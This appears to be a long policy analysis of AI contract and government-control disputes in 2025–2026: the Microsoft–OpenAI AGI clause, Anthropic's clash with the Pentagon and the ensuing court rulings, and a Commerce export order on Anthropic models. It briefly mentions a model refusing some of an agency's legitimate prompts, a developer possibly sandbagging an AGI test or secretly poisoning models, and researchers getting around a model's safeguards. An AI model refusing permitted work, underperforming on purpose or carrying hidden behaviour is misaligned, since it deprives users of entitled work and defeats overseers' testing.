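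Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Apple earns about $100 billion a year without AGI, while a laboratory could build AGI, use it only for its own research and earn nothing from it directly. The test was also unclear as an accounting rule, because it depended on the *ability* to generate profits. That ability has to be forecast, and each company could have hired bankers to produce the forecast it preferred.

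Published accounts of the 2023 terms seem to differ on whether Microsoft had rights to AGI. The Decoder cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator, studied the contracts for 15 months to see whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it recorded that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to intellectual property relating to AGI. GeekWire also reports that a declaration by OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models. The contract may have contained more than one test, but the CMA's published decision is too heavily redacted to confirm this.

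### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft a chance to remove the clause's threat to its access to OpenAI's technology. The 2019 agreement let Microsoft veto changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI needed its approval. OpenAI needed it by the end of the year, because new money from a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by then.

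OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusivity would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

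Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with others, which the earlier terms had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply. OpenAI set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they did not constrain Microsoft much at first.

Before these changes, Microsoft could have lost access to all of OpenAI's later models after a declaration. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring early, but it had a strong reason to hesitate because Microsoft was its largest investor and, until January 2025, the exclusive supplier of its computers. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still have gained from a verified declaration, because it could have stopped sharing revenue once it had paid what it already owed, and could have sold its models through other clouds. Microsoft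 would have gained from delay for the same reasons, but it also had a small reason to welcome a declaration, since the computing limits applied only until then.

The October terms classed models intended only for internal use as research, and Microsoft's rights to research would end once the panel verified AGI. A laboratory will probably use its first AGI internally before selling it. On a plain reading, OpenAI could therefore have kept that system from Microsoft after the panel's verdict by not releasing it.

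The panel gave OpenAI less reason to declare AGI too soon, since a rejected claim would have embarrassed the company and earned it no money. But if OpenAI preferred not to declare AGI, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, the announced terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start a review.

OpenAI's announcement named no panel members, no method of choosing them and no measurable test for AGI, so the experts would have had to interpret the same loose definition as the board before them. A panel with both Agüera y Arcas and Bach, who disagree about what counts as AGI, might never have reached a verdict. The choice of members could easily have decided the result, and the companies would have fought over that instead.

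### The removal in April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft also kept its exclusive right to host certain OpenAI services, which limited what Amazon could sell. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but did not take legal action.

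The assurance lasted exactly two months. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published new terms in identical words. According to The Decoder, Altman and Nadella had negotiated them in person over a few weeks.

| Term | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
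| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models | Ended |
| Clouds on which OpenAI may sell | Microsoft's only, for most services to developers | Any, though products normally reach Microsoft's first |

OpenAI's payments stay at 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and neither company disclosed the cap. The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The announcement did not mention the panel, the research rights or the computing limits, but as Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract.

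The companies replaced the AGI condition with dates and sums of money, which an accountant can check. But the dates apply regardless of what a system can do. If OpenAI builds superintelligence in 2029 and sells it as a product, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about three more years, and OpenAI will still owe Microsoft a share of its revenue until the end of 2030 or until the payments reach the cap.

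### Failure or bargaining chip

The clause arguably failed. Over seven years and several drafts, two willing companies did not produce a definition they could apply, and each draft moved further from what the system could do. The amount of money at stake also grew. In 2019 Microsoft was risking $1 billion on a vague definition, but by October 2025 it held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Few companies would let a rival's board, or a panel with no agreed test, make a decision affecting that much money.

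The opposing argument is that the clause was never likely to operate as written, and gave OpenAI something to trade. In October 2025, OpenAI could bargain with the clause when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft approved the restructuring and, in the same deal, secured access to models made after AGI. The two companies reached this agreement without a lawsuit, unlike OpenAI and Musk.

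Fearon's model of bargaining helps explain why the companies avoided a lawsuit. Suing would have been expensive for both, and exclusivity, years of access and shares of revenue are all easy to divide, so they had plenty of room for a deal. But vague contract wording can also make both sides overconfident. If each company had put its own chances of winning at 70% and expected a lawsuit to cost it 15% of the stakes, no deal would have satisfied both.

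It is uncertain how much the clause contributed. GeekWire's documents come largely from exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support his claims. OpenAI also had other things to offer in 2025, above all its huge order for cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a trade in April 2026 in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales. By then the clause probably had little bargaining value, because Microsoft had already secured its licence through 2032.

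The bargaining account persuasively explains why the companies stayed out of court, but the clause failed as a plan for who would hold AGI. It was meant to keep AGI out of an investor's hands for the benefit of humanity. Humanity was not a party to the contract, so OpenAI and Microsoft could change the clause whenever they both wanted to. OpenAI, which gave up little when it made the promise, abandoned it when it needed Microsoft's consent to raise more money.

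### What a better trigger would need

Drug licences show how a contractual trigger can work. A small biotechnology firm often licenses a compound to a large one in return for a payment due when a regulator approves the drug. Approval is public, and neither company controls the regulator. No regulator certifies AGI, so the parties to an AI contract would have to agree on their own test, preferably before either knew who would gain if a system passed it.

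Such a test could draw tasks from real occupations, keep them secret until the day, and have outside specialists grade the work. The contract would have to specify the computing budget and the software, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark. A simpler metric such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be easier to check but less closely related to what the parties care about. The testers would also need access to unreleased models, or a developer could avoid the trigger by keeping its best system in-house. Either party should be able to demand a test, or the contract should require one every few months. Deliberate underperformance would remain a problem as long as the developer gained from a low score.

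If one verdict transfers $100 billion, the parties have reason to spend years litigating a one-point difference in a score. A contract could weaken that incentive by reducing exclusivity or payments in ten steps as the system performs a larger share of tasks well, so that no single measurement would affect more than about $10 billion. It could also set a final date for each right in case the graders never agree. The October 2025 terms set such a date for research rights but not for exclusivity.

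Even with a perfect test, the companies could still have deleted the 2019 promise from the contract. To prevent that, the contract would have had to require consent to the deletion from someone with a duty to the intended beneficiaries and no stake in the next funding round. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to fill that role, but it also controlled the company that needed the money.

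## Anthropic and the Pentagon on who decides how a model is used

Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their contract in private because both wanted to keep doing business. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for anything the law allows, and Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses. The Pentagon then turned to powers that no private customer has.

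The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling that Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, though partly because the government offered little evidence. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a closely related question.

### A contract with two limits

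American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's operations. Staff were already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners.

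Anthropic's usage policy gave the Pentagon more freedom than ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine kill without a human decision.

These two limits were purely contractual. Once Anthropic delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it could not read the users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not make a change unnoticed through an update, because it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested before installing it.

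The Pentagon could therefore run the model and shut it down, while Anthropic could only train the next one. If officials had broken the agreement, Anthropic might never have found out.

But training can restrict a customer without any contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. But the government repeatedly cited the incident in its briefs because it is an example of a developer's choices interfering with an agency's work.

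### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to include similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the same two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

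Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake would do. That objection could stop applying as models improve. His objection to surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and a capable model could turn such records into a profile of every citizen at little cost. If the law does not cover such uses, a promise to obey it protects people less than it seems to.

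The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a practice or refuse to pay for it, and judges can stop what is illegal. The public has no comparable control over Amodei. Under a promise to use Claude only lawfully, the Pentagon would still be bound by every limit Congress has enacted, and would reject only the extra limits a supplier had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

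There was also a practical worry about who would decide whether a doubtful case fell under a written limit. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them, in real time, for an exception. An officer could then be waiting for a supplier's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy, and the account of the December conversation rests on Michael's word. Even so, this is again a question of residual control rights, because "all lawful uses" would have let the Pentagon decide every case that the contract did not foresee.

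Anthropic replied that it did not want to run the military. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the limits as based on what a manufacturer knows about how its product fails. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it still found the limits unacceptable.

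Both positions have a weakness. The government's own lawyers usually decide what counts as "lawful", often in secret, so the people the limit is supposed to restrain partly control it. A company's terms of sale start to look like public policy that nobody voted for when only a handful of companies can make a frontier model. If many firms made the product, one firm's refusal to sell would matter little.

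### The ultimatum and its two opposite threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

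A supply chain designation guards against sabotage by letting the secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for intelligence, command and weapons if an adversary might tamper with them. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Congress created the power after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. No secretary had ever applied it to an American company.

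Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, and willful refusal is a crime. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in 2025.

Using the act to remove Anthropic's limits would have been a much bolder step, but technically easy, because the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and only a promise kept officials from using them as they liked. The law was less clear. Regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government might have answered that a usage restriction is not a term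 of sale under the regulations. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on the question.

The act would also give the government less power over later models, because it is much easier to order a company to deliver something it already makes than to make its researchers build a better one or stop them from resigning. The export order of June 2026 restricted access instead of compelling supply.

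Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. They don't contradict each other completely, because a government can sensibly believe that a product is indispensable and its maker unreliable. But an official who seriously expected sabotage from a company would be unlikely to force that company to keep supplying the army.

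The threats raised the financial cost of refusing. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. The government did not rebut this estimate. On 26 February Amodei refused anyway, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

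### The measures of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. But he gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

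A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would bar a firm that sold food to an army base from using Claude to answer customers' emails. But Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

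The paperwork followed, with Michael's four-page risk assessment dated Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, and the company received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hours after the break with Anthropic, and shortly before the United States went to war with Iran, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal did not include the contractual limits that Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI and the Pentagon instead described a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. As the head of a competitor, he was not a neutral judge. A technical safeguard that worked could restrict a customer more than a contract clause would if the supplier could not detect breaches, but outsiders had no way to test the safety layer.

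OpenAI's deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could replace at least part of what it was giving up. Some OpenAI employees disagreed with the government's treatment of Anthropic. Acting in a personal capacity, they and employees of Google filed a brief supporting the company.

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, since other suppliers were available and Amodei had offered an orderly exit. Lin concluded that the government wanted a public example that would deter other companies. This fits the January order to put the same clause into every AI contract. A buyer that must negotiate with several suppliers may find it worthwhile to fight one of them, despite heavy losses, if the others then give in. The usual reasoning about a bargaining range leaves out that benefit because it counts only what the two parties lose by fighting.

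Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the Pentagon could not see everything Anthropic had trained into the model. Government lawyers later argued that the company might secretly shape a model to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the sanctions by signing on 27 February. If so, the two sides faced a commitment problem, because Anthropic could make no promise that the Pentagon would believe.

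### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. The older law, from a 2010 defense bill, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns manipulation by "any person", which is much broader. Companies must challenge a designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both Washington and San Francisco.

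| | Designation under the older law | Designation under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | Lin blocked it on 26 March, along with the wider bans | The judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Next step | The government appealed the March order to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

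Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* in the Northern District of California stopped the agencies from enforcing the measures while the case went on, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

The judges in Washington were considering only the designation under the 2018 act, and they left it in force. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. They decided who should bear the risk in the meantime, not who was right. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, nevertheless called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. From April, Anthropic was protected from the wider bans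 but could not work on the Pentagon's sensitive systems.

### The August judgment

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, at least in part. The most important claim was about free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for speaking on public matters, and Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the sanctions. Much of the proof came from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the company's risk level rose partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

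The government argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while praising the product, and because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This finding is probably the easiest to challenge on appeal, because Hegseth demanded in his ultimatum that Anthropic sign, not that it stop talking, which makes it hard to separate the refusal from the publicity as causes.

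Lin also explained why the government could not defend the sanctions as an ordinary customer's decision. The law gives an agency some latitude when it drops a contractor over something the contractor said. But the government had barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security and told private firms to shun it. Lin held that the government had acted as a sovereign, though she thought Anthropic would also have won under the looser test for contracting decisions.

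On due process, she found that the government had labeled the company a security threat and taken away its right to compete for federal work without giving it a chance to respond. A response would have let Anthropic correct Michael's memo, which wrongly assumed that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration of 17 March but left it out of another a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually abandoned it.

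The third successful claim relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to stay within their powers and give genuine reasons for their actions. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On the designation, Lin held that the older law covers hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. The rules required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

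She also suspected that the official reasons were a pretext. The memo calling the company an unacceptable threat was hard to reconcile with the "very close" email and with the government's interest in Mythos. White House officials discussed Mythos with Amodei in April, and according to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency was beginning to use it.

Anthropic's fourth success was against individual agencies. Lin found that the Pentagon and eight others, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude. She ruled against Anthropic on five more, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic lost its remaining claim entirely. Lin held that it had not shown that the president lacked the authority to order agencies to stop using its products.

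By the summer the government had a better technical argument than the one in Michael's memo. Its lawyers said the danger was that Anthropic could "poison" future versions in ways that no test would reveal. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, that it decides when to install a new one, and that any other AI supplier could do the same kind of harm. She was right on the record before her, since the government had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. But we can conclude little from that about whether such tests can catch behavior that a skilled developer has deliberately hidden.

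### The September ruling and the appeals

On 3 September, a week after Lin's judgment, the Pentagon said that the designation still stood. The designation under the 2018 act did still stand, because her ruling had not affected it.

Two of the three judges in Washington had already been more sympathetic to the worry about hidden behavior. At the hearing in May, Gregory Katsas said that the government might reasonably fear a model that was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin was less impressed by this point, because every frontier model is a black box, which is a reason to be careful with all of them rather than to exclude one company.

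In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, the majority found no breach of the 2018 act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

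The two courts differed partly because they examined different laws and measures. The 2018 act does not require an adversary, and the designation under it covered only the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them, while Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott. But the courts also disagreed about much the same events, which Lin saw as punishment for speech and the majority in Washington saw as a defensible judgment about security. The majority's view is appealing because judges know little about running a war and would bear none of the blame if a model failed in one. However, if a secretary may infer danger from a supplier's stubbornness, almost any supplier that bargains hard could be designated.

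Anthropic made that argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, writing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision created new uncertainty for contractors. However, CCIA had backed Anthropic in court, and its members sell to the government. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the more specific criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms, while Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

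As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Both sides had agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's March order until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

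Meanwhile, the Pentagon finished removing Claude. It said in a statement that became public in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the targeting and analysis system built by the software company Palantir.

### The question that neither court answered

Both courts decided what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its demands. Lin's judgment bars the government from excluding Anthropic from all federal work, or from business with military contractors, for arguing in public. The September ruling lets the government keep Anthropic's product out of government systems. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, or who should set the limits if it does. Lin described those limits as a matter of great public concern, which is why Anthropic's speech about them deserved protection, but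 she expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The practical outcome by October was close to what Amodei had offered during the negotiations. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon stopped using Claude, a model its secretary admired. Anthropic had spent seven months in court to reach this outcome.

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own contracts, and the military could buy from a company with looser limits. Such limits hold only if every capable supplier insists on them or the law binds the government to them. The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, but a defense secretary can rewrite it. Congress could write both limits into law, which would meet the government's objection that unelected executives were making the rules. It would also have to give someone outside the Pentagon the right to inspect how officials use the models,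 because otherwise lawmakers would know no more about a breach than Anthropic did.

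## The 2026 US export order and government control of model access

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department claimed authority over who could use Anthropic's models and ordered the company to withhold its two newest from every foreign national. Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon over how officials could use Claude. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after private talks. Within weeks, federal officials were reportedly choosing who received new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. As of October, they had not published the rules for those decisions.

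### From the letter of 12 June to its withdrawal

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had promised a voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. It directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers could then give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the executive order did not create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

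Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the White House learned of it.

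Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that an unnamed official also said the government had tried and failed to get a pause. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

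The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including foreign users abroad, students in the United States on visas and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

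Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no time to check users' citizenship, so it switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It left its older models running.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable came back worldwide the next day.

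Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often than the old filter during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

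According to Spencer Fane's account of the final letter, Anthropic committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered government testers early access to important new models, staff to work beside them, and a share of its computing power for joint research. Neither side published the exact terms.

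Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It set no criteria for doing so and promised no warning or hearing.

### A veto without ownership

An export licence requirement lets the government block some transfers of a product. Nationalization would give it ownership of the product or the company, and the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for what it took.

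| Power | Under the June order | If the government had nationalized the models |
|---|---|---|
| Train and modify | Anthropic, but foreign staff needed a licence to touch the two models | Government |
| Run | Anthropic | Government |
| Share | Anthropic for Americans; Commerce decided for everyone else | Government |
| Restrict or shut down | Anthropic, and Commerce in effect | Government |
| Take the revenue | Anthropic, from permitted customers | Government, after paying compensation |

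The government lost little by requiring a licence, because Anthropic and its customers bore the losses. The requirement didn't give officials a copy of the weights or the power to order better safeguards, but they obtained the new filter and the commitments because Anthropic needed their permission to resume sales. In a column republished in The Straits Times as *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat wrote that such struggles could lead to de facto nationalization. The June settlement stopped well short of that, since Anthropic still chose what to train and kept its income. But a government that can repeatedly delay a company's main product can bargain for influence over nearly anything else the company does.

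### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling a particular company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect without public consultation. BIS has often sent them to chip companies about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

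Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

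Critics objected that nothing had been exported. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the advice is still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many members thought BIS lacked it. This is weaker evidence than the agency's advice, because legislators also pass bills to clarify powers an agency already has.

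Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defense based on distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Foreign users could use distillation to extract much of what makes a model valuable without seeing its weights. But BIS does not count it as an export to give a finished program to a foreigner in the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that distillation should not be treated more harshly.

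Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model that writes part of an attack for a foreign user has arguably sent such information abroad. This argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, but hardly harmless ones such as a translated menu. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

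The order's breadth was also hard to reconcile with a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. Commerce could have answered that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere. But the officer could also borrow an American's account, which the order did not restrict, so nationality was a poor test of the danger Lutnick described.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter Commerce had issued did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

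Commerce's legal case was strongest for restricting foreign employees who could access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein points out that doing so could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The critics were probably right about ordinary users, but no court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. Continuing the case would have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary judicial review that allowed Judge Lin to examine the Pentagon's reasons. Legion would have had to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce avoided a ruling by lifting the order and can still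 claim the same authority.

### The security case and the companies' reply

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass had unlocked the same abilities in Fable, attackers could have begun using them against hospitals or power companies that night. Nobody can take back stolen data, but Anthropic could restore a suspended model within a day. Officials also had a reason to act before any public debate, which would have advertised a working bypass.

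Suppose that a needless suspension does 1 unit of harm a day and that leaving a serious bypass open does 100. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds about 1%. This is a strong argument for acting on a Friday evening with little information, but it gets weaker every day because testers can find out how serious the bypass is.

Anthropic's tests suggested that the threat was minor. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws that Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CAISI could have repeated the tests within days. If Anthropic was right, foreigners could still get the help that the order denied them from a Chinese company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open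 letter calling the threat overstated.

Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but he did not disclose that evaluation. On the public evidence, a suspension over the weekend was defensible, but 18 days is much harder to justify. The commitments about future releases went beyond the bypass that had prompted the order.

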